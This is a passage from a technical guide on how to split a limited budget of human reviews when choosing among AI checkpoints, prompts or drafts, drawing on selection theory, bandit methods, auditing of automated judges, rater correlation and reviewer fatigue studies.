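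Tang (1938), in *Certain statistical problems arising in plant breeding*, asked whether a sugar-beet breeder should test more varieties on fewer plots each, or fewer varieties on more plots each. Cochran in 1951 and Finney from 1956 worked out the gain for a fixed amount of testing, as Young (1968) recounts in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Screening Procedures*. Young also warns against choosing the number of plots to reach statistical significance. Breeders already know that their varieties differ, and they could test new ones on the land they would need to prove it.

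### The selection formula

Suppose the true pass rates of the available checkpoints follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the "spread". A single review has a standard deviation of *e*, so an average of *n* reviews has an error variance of *e*²/*n*. The observed averages therefore vary for two reasons, and the share of their variance that comes from real differences is called the reliability:

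reliability = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²/*n*)

The best estimate of a checkpoint's true lead over the average is its observed lead multiplied by the reliability. The winner's observed lead is, on average, *M* times the standard deviation of the observed averages, where *M* is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying that lead by the reliability gives

expected gain = *s* · *M* · √reliability, with *n* = *T*/*K*

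The usual budget of 960 reviews gives 16 checkpoints 60 reviews each. With a spread of 5 percentage points and a single-review noise of 45 points (about right for pass/fail marks when pass rates are near 72%), the reliability is 0.43. The winner appears to be 13.5 points better than the average checkpoint but is really about 5.8 points better.

| Candidates | Reviews each | Best on the list (*M*, in spreads) | √reliability | Gain in spreads | Gain in points |
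|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 120 | 1.42 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 60 | 1.77 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 5.8 |
| 32 | 30 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 1.08 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 15 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 4.6 |

The even split does best near 16 candidates, and any number from 10 to 20 comes within 2% of the highest gain. Admitting only four is slightly worse than admitting 64.

With a quarter of the budget (240 reviews), the best number of candidates is about 8 and the gain is 0.74 spreads. With four times the budget (3,840 reviews), the best number is about 32 and the gain is 1.60 spreads. Each time the budget quadruples, the team should roughly double both the number of candidates and the reviews for each, which increases the gain by a little over 0.4 spreads. *Optimal Replication in Selection Experiments* (1996) likewise finds that the value of a crop trial rises only logarithmically,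 even when breeders choose the best number of plots per variety.

The best number also depends on the spread. Doubling the spread changes it as much as quadrupling the budget does. A small pilot gives a poor estimate of the spread. With 15 reviews for each of 16 checkpoints, the expected variance of the averages is 160, of which 135 is noise and 25 comes from the spread, but the estimate of the total has a standard error of about 58. Records from earlier projects are a better guide. A wrong guess does little harm, though, because 16 candidates give at least 94% of the best possible gain whether the spread is 2.5, 5 or 10 points.

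Young cites a 1959 result by Curnow that, under certain conditions, selecting from fewer than five candidates in a single round is never the best choice. When the noise is overwhelming, √reliability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, so the gain is proportional to *M*/√*K*, which is highest at *K* = 5. A team with very few reviews would therefore do better to compare five prompts roughly than two carefully, as long as the three extra prompts come from an equally good supply.

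Candidate quality may not be close to normally distributed. In drug screening, Davies treated compounds as either active or inactive. Suppose 5% of prompts have a pass rate 20 percentage points higher than the rest, which are all equal. If the team splits 960 reviews evenly, it picks one of the good prompts roughly 53% of the time when it admits 16, 63% when it admits 32, and 57% when it admits 64. Admitting more than 16 helps here because a list of 16 has a 44% chance of including no good prompts.

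### Why several rounds justify a longer list

An even split gives each extra candidate a full share of the reviews, while elimination gives an extra weak candidate only the few reviews before its first cut. If the team added two more 50% checkpoints to the running example, the even split's measure of difficulty would rise from 1,600 to 1,800. H2, the measure for elimination, would stay at 200, although Sequential Halving would need a fifth round.

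Young calculated the gain from selecting crop varieties over several rounds, using the same amount of land and keeping the same proportion of varieties in each round, and counting all earlier results. For 16 candidates and four rounds, this is Sequential Halving with the old scores kept. The table applies Young's calculations to a budget of 1,620 reviews, with the same spread and noise as before. The figure of 1.7 is interpolated between two of Young's values.

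| Candidates | Gain in one round | Gain in four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.47 spreads | about 1.7 spreads |
| 100 | 1.09 spreads | 1.95 spreads |

The team does better with 16 candidates if it runs a single round, but with 100 if it runs four. The figures assume that the team keeps 1/16 or 1/100 of a very large supply, so they somewhat overstate the gain from exactly 16 or 100 candidates, but this doesn't change which number is better in either case.

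With 100 candidates, each gets four reviews in the first of the four rounds. Then 32 get about 13 each, ten get about 40 each, and three get about 130 each. After only four reviews, the best of the 100 has barely more than an even chance of surviving the first cut. The method still works well because several other very good candidates are likely to survive.

Young also calculated how many candidates are worth testing. At this level of noise, a team that wants to keep one of 100 candidates should test only 16 in a single round, 40 in two rounds, and all 100 in three. With one round, testing 16 rather than all 100 raises the team's gain by about a third. With five times as many reviews, the best numbers are 45 for one round, 170 for two and 370 for three. A team with two or three rounds would then benefit from finding more candidates, though Young puts the extra gain at only 1% to 4%.

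Most of the benefit of adding rounds comes from the second. If we select one candidate in 100 at the higher noise level, a second round raises the gain by 72%, a third adds another 10%, and a fourth adds 4%. Curnow reached a similar conclusion in 1961, after including the costs of breeding and testing. With two rounds, it was worth testing many more varieties on the same area of land than with one, and the expected gain was 15% to 20% higher.

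### Settling for a good candidate

A team rarely needs the best prompt out of thousands. If it would accept any prompt in the top 10%, a random sample of 16 has an 81% chance of containing one, and a sample of 29 has a 95% chance. These figures are nearly the same whether there are 400 prompts or 40,000. A random sample of 16 from 400 has only a 4% chance of including the single best prompt.

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019) show in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* that if *m* out of *K* candidates are good enough, the number of reviews needed to find one grows with *K*/*m*, not with *K*. For example, if *m* candidates have the same high mean and all the others have means lower by ε, finding one of the *m* takes about *K*/(*m*ε²) reviews, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

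Finding a good candidate takes far fewer reviews than proving that it is good. To prove that its choice is within five points of the best, a team has to review every candidate at least once, because an unreviewed one might be far better. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson show the difference on 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest, with votes simulated from real ones. For a wide range of tolerances, their method settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB, a standard fixed-confidence method. LUCB needed several million votes to certify that a caption was within 0.32 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1, a margin too wide to be much use.

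Ordinary halving also works better when several candidates are good enough, and the team does not have to specify what counts as good enough. *Revisiting Simple Regret* proves this using a measure of difficulty that is calculated from only the unacceptable candidates and divided by the number that are comfortably acceptable, meaning within half the tolerance. If the runner-up in the running example passes 78% of the time, the difficulty of finding the best checkpoint is 5,000. If the team would accept any checkpoint within five points of the best, the difficulty is only 89, up to logarithmic factors. The near tie makes the best checkpoint hard to identify, but it helps here because either of the top two is acceptable.

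If there are more candidates than reviews, the team can't even review each one once. It has to work with a random subset, and the best size for that subset depends on how many good candidates there are, which it doesn't know. The same paper proposes Bracketing Sequential Halving, which tries several sizes at once:

1. Draw a small random set of candidates and run halving on it.
2. As the reviewing goes on, draw larger sets, each about twice the size of the one before, and run halving on those too.
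3. Divide new reviews equally among all the sets.
4. At any time, recommend the set winner with the highest average.

The researchers tested this on three caption contests with 4,389 to 6,509 captions each, again simulating votes from recorded ones. In the contest with 5,969 captions, after 4,000 votes, the chosen caption was on average about 0.11 below the best, compared with about 0.18 for the earlier bracketing method. Few review teams have thousands of candidates, but a team that asks a model for 2,000 prompts and has 960 reviews also has fewer reviews than candidates.

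### An unlimited supply

In *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, Carpentier and Valko (2015) study a team that can always draw another candidate at random. How many it should draw depends on how common candidates near the top are. They describe this with a number β, where the share of candidates within a distance ε of the best possible score is roughly proportional to ε^β. Halving the distance halves the share if β is 1 but cuts it to an eighth if β is 3, so excellent candidates are rarer when β is higher.

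When β is below 2, the team should draw a number of candidates proportional to *T*^(β/2). For β = 1 this is the square root of the budget, so four times the budget justifies twice as many candidates, as in the table for the even split. When β is above 2, the number should grow in proportion to *T*/ln *T*, which is almost as fast as the budget. The theory doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so the team can use it to adjust the length of a list that has worked before, but not to choose the length of the first one.

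How fast the expected loss shrinks also depends on β. For β below 2, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times the budget, compared with about eight times for β = 3. Carpentier and Valko prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. They also show that a team interested only in its final choice should draw more candidates than one that wants good results throughout testing, because it isn't penalized for trying bad ones.

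The rarity of good candidates matters a great deal for a team with 960 reviews, though it stops mattering at extremely low risks of failure. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) shows that, as the permitted risk approaches zero, a team with a fixed budget needs essentially the same number of reviews whether 1% or 99% of the candidates reach the target score. This is because telling good candidates from slightly worse ones then takes more reviews than coming across a good one. A budget of 960 reviews is far too small for risks that low.

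### Rare failures need depth

The gain formula is about average quality. A team may care more about a rare but serious failure, such as a checkpoint that gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of its answers. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in *n* independent reviews is

1 − 0.99^*n*

With 60 reviews per checkpoint, the chance of seeing the failure is only 45%, so an even split over 16 checkpoints will miss it more often than not. Reaching 95% takes 299 reviews per checkpoint, and a budget of 960 covers three checkpoints at that level.

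If 60 reviews find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. After 299 reviews with no failures, that limit is 1%. Comparing failure rates takes even more reviews. If one checkpoint fails 1% of the time and another 3%, the team needs about 390 reviews of each for the true difference to be twice the standard deviation of the measured difference.

Elimination already gives the finalists much of this depth. Under Sequential Halving, each of the last two checkpoints in the running example gets 225 reviews, enough for a 90% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs. The H1-balanced timetable gives each of them 274 reviews, which raises the chance to 94%. This works if reviewers look for the failure in every output they read and the team is willing to drop a finalist that proves dangerous. The team should then keep a third or fourth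 candidate in reserve, since both finalists may fail.

### Automated screening before human review

Young notes that breeders would use any hint of poor performance to choose which varieties to discard before testing, rather than discard them entirely at random. For language models, an automated judge is the obvious source of such hints. It can score thousands of outputs at little cost, so the team can start with a much longer list and have people review only the candidates that score best.

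Even a mediocre judge can help a lot. Suppose the team has 160 checkpoints, and the judge's average scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the checkpoints' true quality. The 16 with the highest scores will be, on average, almost 0.9 spreads above the average of all 160. Dividing the 960 human reviews evenly among those 16 and choosing the one with the best reviews adds about 0.95 spreads. The total gain is about 1.8 spreads, or 9 points, compared with 1.15 spreads if the 16 are picked at random.

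| Correlation between judge and true quality | Approximate gain in spreads |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0 (useless) | 1.15 |
| −0.2 (misleading) | 0.8 |

A judge whose scores are unrelated to human preferences does no harm here beyond its cost, but one that gives high scores to outputs people dislike is worse than picking at random. The judge's scores need to correlate with people's across candidates, not just across individual outputs. Its scores may match people's on most outputs and still rank the checkpoints badly, for example because it scores long answers higher and one checkpoint tends to write them. People won't discover this if they read only the outputs that the judge scores highly.

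The remedy is to send people some outputs chosen at random, including ones with low automated scores. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, show how to combine such human audits with automated scores without inheriting the judge's bias. Language models score every output, and the method then gives each output its own probability of going to a person. That probability is higher when the human mark is harder to predict, and it never falls below a fixed minimum. In simplified form, each output contributes

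prediction + (human mark − prediction)/(audit probability)

to the average if a person marks it, and just the prediction if nobody does.

For example, suppose the judge predicts an 80% chance of a pass for a group of outputs that people actually pass only 60% of the time, and each output has a one in four chance of an audit. An unaudited output counts as 0.8, an audited pass as 1.6, and an audited fail as −2.4. On average, these values give 0.6, the true pass rate. The correction works for any prediction made before the human mark is known, however bad, but a good prediction makes the average less noisy. It fails if some outputs have no chance of an audit, so the minimum probability is essential.

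Gao and colleagues' results are also "anytime-valid", meaning the stated confidence holds even if the team checks the estimate after every label and stops as soon as it is precise enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots' answers is better, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

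Being able to check at any time requires many more labels. A team that fixed the size of a simple random sample beforehand and looked once would need at most 385 labels for a 95% interval of that width. A team with a fixed budget and no plan to stop early can use the same correction with an ordinary interval at the end.

The method estimates one average, such as the pass rate of a single checkpoint, and does not choose between candidates. A team could still apply it to each finalist. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with human marks on individual outputs, and the judge scores far more outputs than people read, the correction removes about 36% of the estimate's variance. Sixty human reviews then give about the same precision as 94 reviews without the judge.

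Auditing the checkpoints that the judge rejected is harder. Suppose the team sets aside 96 of its 960 reviews for random outputs from the 144 rejected checkpoints. If the judge's correlation with true quality is 0.5, the rejected checkpoints should be about 5 points worse on average than the 16 it kept. But the measured difference would have a standard error of almost 5 points. With an audit of this size, the team can detect a judge that is badly wrong, but it can't tell a fairly good judge from a useless one.

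## When another review adds information

The formal model treats each review as an independent draw. Real reviews often add less information than independent ones would, because several reviews can share the same source of error. Ten people who read the same unusually good answer will all tend to rate the checkpoint too highly, and a harsh reviewer who reads ten answers will tend to mark all of them too low.

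### The effective number of reviews

Suppose a team averages *n* scores that each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The sum of the scores has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ², where the second part comes from the covariances between pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = σ²/*n* · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of independent scores has a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the correlated scores are worth only

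effective number of reviews = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten readings of one output at *r* = 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent readings. Adding more readings can never raise this number above 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

| Readings of one output | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
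| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

A team can estimate *r* by having two people read each output in a small pilot. If a fraction *p* of marks are passes, the two readers should disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). At a pass rate of 70%, independent marks would differ 42% of the time. If the readers disagree 21% of the time, the estimate of *r* is 0.5. With 50 outputs, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, which is good enough for planning.

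### How long to stay with one output

A team judging a checkpoint can always generate a new answer to a new question, and a reading of that answer brings fresh information. In the running example, each checkpoint gets 60 reviews under the even split. At *r* = 0.5, the team has these options:

| Outputs per checkpoint | Readers per output | Effective number of reviews | Chance of ranking the top two wrongly |
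|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 10% |
| 30 | 2 | 40 | 15% |
| 20 | 3 | 30 | 18% |

One reader per output is best whenever a new output costs no more than a second reading of an old one. Sometimes it costs more, for example if an expert has to prepare background material for each question. The best number of readers per output is then about

√((cost of preparing an output/cost of one reading) · (1 − *r*)/*r*)

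If preparation takes 40 minutes and each reading takes 10, this comes to two readers at *r* = 0.5 and four at *r* = 0.2.

When the candidates are single outputs, such as 16 drafts of one announcement, the team can't generate fresh examples of a draft. It doesn't need them, because it will use the draft itself, even if that draft was a lucky one. If the team picks each reader independently from among the people who will see the announcement, the readers' errors are independent and each new reader adds a full review's worth of information. A new reader adds less when the readers resemble each other more than they resemble that audience, perhaps because they all work in the same office.

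If such a panel's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first reading gives half the information the panel can ever provide, and three readings give three quarters. A fourth raises the effective number of readings only from 1.5 to 1.6, so after three readings the team should usually move on to another draft or look for readers outside the office. The selection formula for the length of the list needs the same adjustment, which favours more drafts with fewer readings each.

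### One rating or two?

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google tested this choice with professional translators in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, most one sentence long. Fifteen English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems translated the same 181 documents. The raters marked each error and its severity, and a formula turned the marks into scores. For each document, the same three people rated every system's translation.

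The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They measured how often a repeat study would confirm the first, meaning that every pair of systems with a statistically significant difference in the first study came out in the same order in the second.

For both language pairs, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with the same total number of ratings but two per translation and half as many documents. Raters disagreed much less about how to rank the systems when their ratings covered many documents. Between two English–Chinese raters, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) was 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 over all the documents they shared. For English–German, it rose from 0.40 to 0.69.

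Giving one rater every system's translation of the same document also helped. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with handing out translations without any such rule. A less strict rule, which gave each rater equal numbers of translations from every system but from different documents, usually produced stability in between.

In the running example, suppose reviewers differ in harshness, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in the pass rates they give. If one person marks all of the best checkpoint's outputs and another marks all of the runner-up's, the difference in harshness adds an error of about 11 points to the comparison, which is more than the true gap of 10. Marking more outputs doesn't reduce this error, but it largely cancels out if each person marks both checkpoints equally often.

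To limit the effect of individual raters, Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although the evidence was mixed. Equal workloads made the English–German studies more stable, but the English–Chinese studies did better when a few people did most of the rating. They also weakly recommend rescaling scores so that each rater's have the same average and spread, which helped most in studies that didn't follow their other advice.

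The results come from expert raters on one task, with at most three ratings per translation. They also concern stability, which is easier to measure than accuracy. A panel that always prefers long, formal sentences could produce the same wrong ranking every time. The advice is for ranking systems, not for scoring each translation. Riley and colleagues mention a 2015 study of crowd workers, which concluded that scores needed at least 15 ratings per item to correlate well with the truth. A team choosing between single outputs needs an accurate score for each one, so one review per output won't be enough.

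### When several readers per output are worthwhile

A later study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), seems to recommend the opposite. It concludes that more ratings per item are often a better use of the budget than more items. Korn and Welty, who both worked on the study, write in a Google Research post, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten.

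The study simulated a comparison between two models that label items, such as possibly toxic comments. It used five sets of probabilities fitted to real human labels, with separate probabilities for each item, such as a 60% chance that a person would call a comment toxic. The human labels and model A's labels were drawn from those probabilities, while model B's were drawn from a version with added noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could show that A was closer to the humans.

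They measured closeness in several ways. "Accuracy" checks whether the model's most common label for each item matches people's most common label. "Total variation" compares the full distributions, so a model does badly if it treats a comment as clearly toxic when people are evenly divided. The table gives the results when the noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities.

| Data set | Accuracy: ratings in total | Accuracy: best number per item | Total variation: ratings in total | Total variation: best number per item |
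|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The best number of ratings per item depends mainly on what the team wants to measure. For accuracy, one or two were best on four of the five data sets, which fits the translation results. Measuring total variation takes many ratings per item, because a single rating gives almost no information about how much people disagree.

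The last figure in the table shows a weakness of the simulation. A budget of 250 ratings, at 240 per item, covers only one tweet. One tweet can be enough in the simulation because model B is noisier on every item. A real checkpoint may be fine on most prompts and fail badly on a few, and the team would have to read many different outputs to find out. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of error or check their results by collecting new ratings. For total variation, their confidence intervals were narrowest with only one to ten ratings per item.

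Whether readers agree about each output doesn't matter to a team that keeps the checkpoint with the highest pass rate, but it can matter in other projects. Suppose every reader passes the same 80% of checkpoint A's outputs and fails the rest, while each of checkpoint B's outputs is passed by 80% of readers and failed by the other 20%. Both checkpoints have a pass rate of 80%, so they look identical with one reader per output. With two readers per output, the readers never disagree on A's outputs but disagree on 32% of B's. A team that cares about this difference can therefore start by having two people read each output in a modest sample.

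### Reviewers' habits

The 2025 simulation treated ratings as unrelated except through the item being rated. But the same person rates many items and brings the same habits to each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied how accounting for this changes a simulation's results.

They resampled real ratings from data sets that record who gave each one. In the simpler version, they drew raters separately for each item, so a harsh rater might affect one item and not the next. In the more realistic version for DICES, they drew each rater together with all of that rater's ratings. For the toxic comments, they kept together each batch of 20 comments that the same raters had rated. "Average difference" in the table is similar to total variation.

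| Data set and measure | Habits ignored: total ratings | Habits ignored: best number per item | Habits included: total ratings | Habits included: best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, average difference | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Toxic comments, average difference | 500 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy | 500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 |

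Including raters' habits raised the best number of raters for the measure that depends on the range of opinion, but not for accuracy. It also raised the budget needed for the toxic comments by a factor of up to five. These numbers are rough. The researchers tried nothing above 100 ratings per item, and when they made the two models more alike, the best number of raters for the toxic comments rose only from 8 to 10.

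These results support using more people more strongly than they support reading each output more often. In the DICES data, everyone rated every conversation, so more ratings per conversation always meant more people. A review team can add people without adding ratings per output. If 20 people each mark three outputs from every checkpoint, and no output is marked twice, each checkpoint gets 60 marks on 60 outputs, and no one person's habits count for more than a twentieth of the result.

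### Comparing candidates on the same questions

Correlation between reviews of the same candidate wastes reviews, but correlation between reviews of different candidates can save them. Suppose two checkpoints answer the same *n* questions, and their scores on a question have correlation ρ. The difference between their averages then has

variance = (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)/*n*

With separate questions, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. When the questions are shared, ρ is usually positive because a hard question tends to lower both scores. If the same person marks both answers, that person's harshness also affects both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes these shared effects.

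In the running example, σ1 and σ2 are 0.40 and 0.46, so the variance per question is 0.37 if the checkpoints answer separate questions and 0.19 if they answer the same questions and ρ is 0.5. Pairing then has about the same effect as doubling the number of reviews. Only the best checkpoint passes on 15% of the questions, and only the runner-up passes on 5%. On the other 80%, both pass or both fail, so those questions don't help the team decide which is better. The table shows the chance of ranking these two checkpoints wrongly under the even split, and in the final of Successive Rejects if both reach it.

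| Correlation between the two checkpoints' scores | Even split, 60 questions | Successive Rejects, 164 questions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 12% | 2.7% |
| 0 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.15% |

Pairing requires no extra reviews, and each checkpoint answers as many different questions as before. It does harm only if the correlation is negative, which could happen if one checkpoint does well on exactly the questions where the other does poorly. Checkpoints from the same training run probably have much in common, so they are good candidates for pairing. Drafts of the same text already answer the same question, but the team can still pair them by reader by having each person read all the drafts.

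### Elimination with shared questions

Most of the theory in the earlier sections assumes that scores from different candidates are independent. Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023), in *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, dropped this assumption for the fixed-confidence problem. Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, apply the idea to a fixed budget. Their method, Synchronized Successive Rejects, adds paired comparisons to ordinary Successive Rejects:

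1. Ask all the remaining models the same new questions.
2. When it is time for a cut, compare the models on the questions they have all answered, and drop the worst.
3. Continue with new questions for the survivors until one model is left.

Elimination suits pairing because all the survivors have had the same number of reviews at every cut. With the original timetable, the team in the running example would put 21 questions to all 16 checkpoints before the first cut, and the two finalists would end up with 164 questions in common. Adaptive allocation suits pairing less well. UCB-E would give about 600 reviews to the best checkpoint and 94 to the runner-up, so they could share at most 94 questions.

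Lyu and colleagues prove that the guarantee improves as the models become more similar, and the method has no settings to tune. Across 15 standard benchmarks, it had a lower average error rate than every method they compared it with. It also needed the smallest budget to identify the best model reliably in the worst case. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* reports a possible threefold saving. The scores came from benchmarks, so the tests don't show how similar human reviewers' scores would be across models.

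Synchronized Successive Rejects did less well in an outside test. Xie and colleagues compared it and other methods with GittinsEval, their Bayesian method that weighs the value of further reviews against their cost. On the MMLU tasks, with 1,500 candidates each, the better version of GittinsEval had substantially lower regret than these methods, especially with small budgets. It did this despite treating all candidates as independent, and Xie and colleagues name better use of the correlations between them as future work. With that many candidates, quickly deciding which ones to ignore may matter more than comparing the survivors precisely. A team with 16 checkpoints has far fewer to rule out. Part of GittinsEval's advantage also came from starting beliefs that Xie and colleagues took from the score tables themselves.

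Pairing can also help a team that wants a guarantee and can keep reviewing until it has one. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, present PACE, a method for finding the best few models, or for checking whether a particular model is among them. It treats each possible answer as a claim to bet against:

1. Give each claim, such as "A and C are the two best models", an account containing 1 unit.
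2. Use past scores to find the comparison that contradicts the claim most. If B has averaged 51% and C 49%, this is B against C.
3. Bet part of the account that B will beat C on the next question. The account grows if B scores higher and shrinks if C does.
4. Reject the claim if its account reaches 20.

If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the team checks after every question. Each bet depends only on the difference between scores on the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out.

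PACE can also save reviews by testing only the models whose position is still in doubt. At question *t*, it tests all the models with probability 1/√*t*, which is still 10% at the hundredth question. A model whose position looked settled can therefore come back into doubt.

Kuang and Xia tested PACE on six benchmarks with 15 models each, to find the top five. The selective version needed 36% to 38% fewer model answers than RankCS, an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee, even though RankCS also stopped querying models once their place was settled. Two methods that don't pair scores finished every run within the budget on only one benchmark, GSM8K, where PACE needed about 90% fewer answers. Part of this gain comes from the betting and the choice of models, so it overstates the benefit of pairing alone.

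Once candidates share questions, the team can also try to avoid questions on which they all do equally well. It doesn't know the marks in advance, but it can see how much the answers differ. When Durmazkeser and colleagues tested SELECT-LLM, the strongest competing method on 17 of the 23 data sets was simply to choose the questions on which the models agreed least. These questions are unusual, though, so pass rates on them don't show how well a checkpoint will do in ordinary use.

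### Using predicted scores without trusting them

If models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, a team can use the scores it has to predict the ones it lacks. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) does this with a method called PULSE, which represents each model and each question as a short list of numbers and combines them to predict the chance that the model answers the question correctly. UCB-E then selects which model to test next.

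Predictions can be consistently too high or too low, so PULSE corrects them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model has answered 20 of them, 14 correctly, and PULSE predicts a 90% chance of success on each of the other 80. The predicted score is (14 + 72) / 100, or 86%. But the model would get only 56 of the remaining 80 right, so its true score is 70%.

PULSE picks one of the 80 questions at random, tests the model on it, and multiplies the prediction error by 80. A correct answer is 0.1 above the prediction, which raises the estimate by 8 points, to 94%. A wrong answer is 0.9 below it, which lowers the estimate by 72 points, to 14%. The model would answer 70% of these questions correctly, so the average estimate is 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 14, or exactly 70%. Each estimate is very noisy, but PULSE averages them over many tests. The same kind of correction removes an automated judge's bias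 when people audit a random sample of its scores.

PULSE also multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, which it lowers when past predictions have been inaccurate. With the ideal weight, the variance of the estimate is at most 1 − ρ² times what it would be without predictions, where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and actual scores. A correlation of 0.3 removes only 9% of the variance, while 0.8 removes 64%. PULSE has to estimate the weight from past data, so the reduction may be smaller.

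Tolochinsky and colleagues used recorded scores for about 4,400 models on six benchmarks. They trained the predictor on the older half of the models and searched for the best of the newer ones, repeating each search 500 times. To pick the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than plain UCB-E. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worst throughout, even compared with using no predictions.

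A review team could not copy this directly, because PULSE learned what each question was like from about 2,200 older models that had already answered the same questions. Sixteen checkpoints with a few dozen human marks each would give much poorer predictions. But the correction works with predictions from any source, so a team that reuses its prompts could base its predictions on the marks people gave to earlier checkpoints.

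## How reviewers change as they work

Nearly all the calculations so far assume that a reviewer judges the two-hundredth output by the same standard as the first. Hardly anyone has tested this on AI outputs, but researchers have followed radiologists, referees, teachers and text annotators through long series of judgements. People's speed, harshness and ability to tell good items from bad can each change without the others changing.

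### Breast screening

In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is why rules require regular breaks in jobs such as airport baggage screening. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the effect in a medical database, but only four were of people doing their real jobs.

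Their own study covers 360 experts in England who examined mammograms (breast X-rays) from about 1.07 million women and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. The researchers sorted these decisions by how many women the expert had examined since last taking a break of at least 20 minutes.

| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
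| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The share of cancers that the experts found did not change significantly, so the recalls they avoided were mostly false alarms. The order of the cases doesn't explain the pattern, because in one arm of the trial two experts examined each list in opposite orders, and recalls fell for both. Breaks partly undid the change. The recall rate was about 5% at the start of a working day, and 4.7% when the researchers also counted sessions that followed shorter breaks.

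Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, found that radiologists in Norway missed slightly more cancers later in a session. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. According to their model, the radiologists flagged 88.6% of cancers when the case was tenth in a session, 86.9% when it was hundredth, and 84.8% when it was two-hundredth. The share of healthy women wrongly flagged also fell, from 5.2% at the tenth case to 3.8% at the two-hundredth. The median reading time fell from 35 seconds for the tenth case to 23 seconds for the 150th.

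The two studies agree more than they seem to. The English estimate implies that the number of cancers found per 1,000 women fell by about 7% between the tenth woman and the two-hundredth (95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise). The Norwegian number fell by 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, which is well inside that interval.

The Norwegian study may also overstate the loss. Some radiologists apparently began with cases that a colleague had already found suspicious, since correct cancer flags were almost twice as common in the first three positions as after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left those three positions out of their model, but known cancers still fell from 4.6 to 4.3 per 1,000 readings between the tenth position and the two-hundredth, so radiologists had fewer cancers to find later in a session, and those may have been harder to see. The study also counted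 a cancer as missed only if the second radiologist had flagged it.

### A shifting threshold

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts' decision threshold moved. Suppose an expert judges how suspicious each mammogram looks and recalls every woman whose mammogram is above some level. Raising that level reduces false alarms but increases missed cancers. An expert who learns to see better can reduce both.

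Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for such decisions, measures the two things separately:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ · (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

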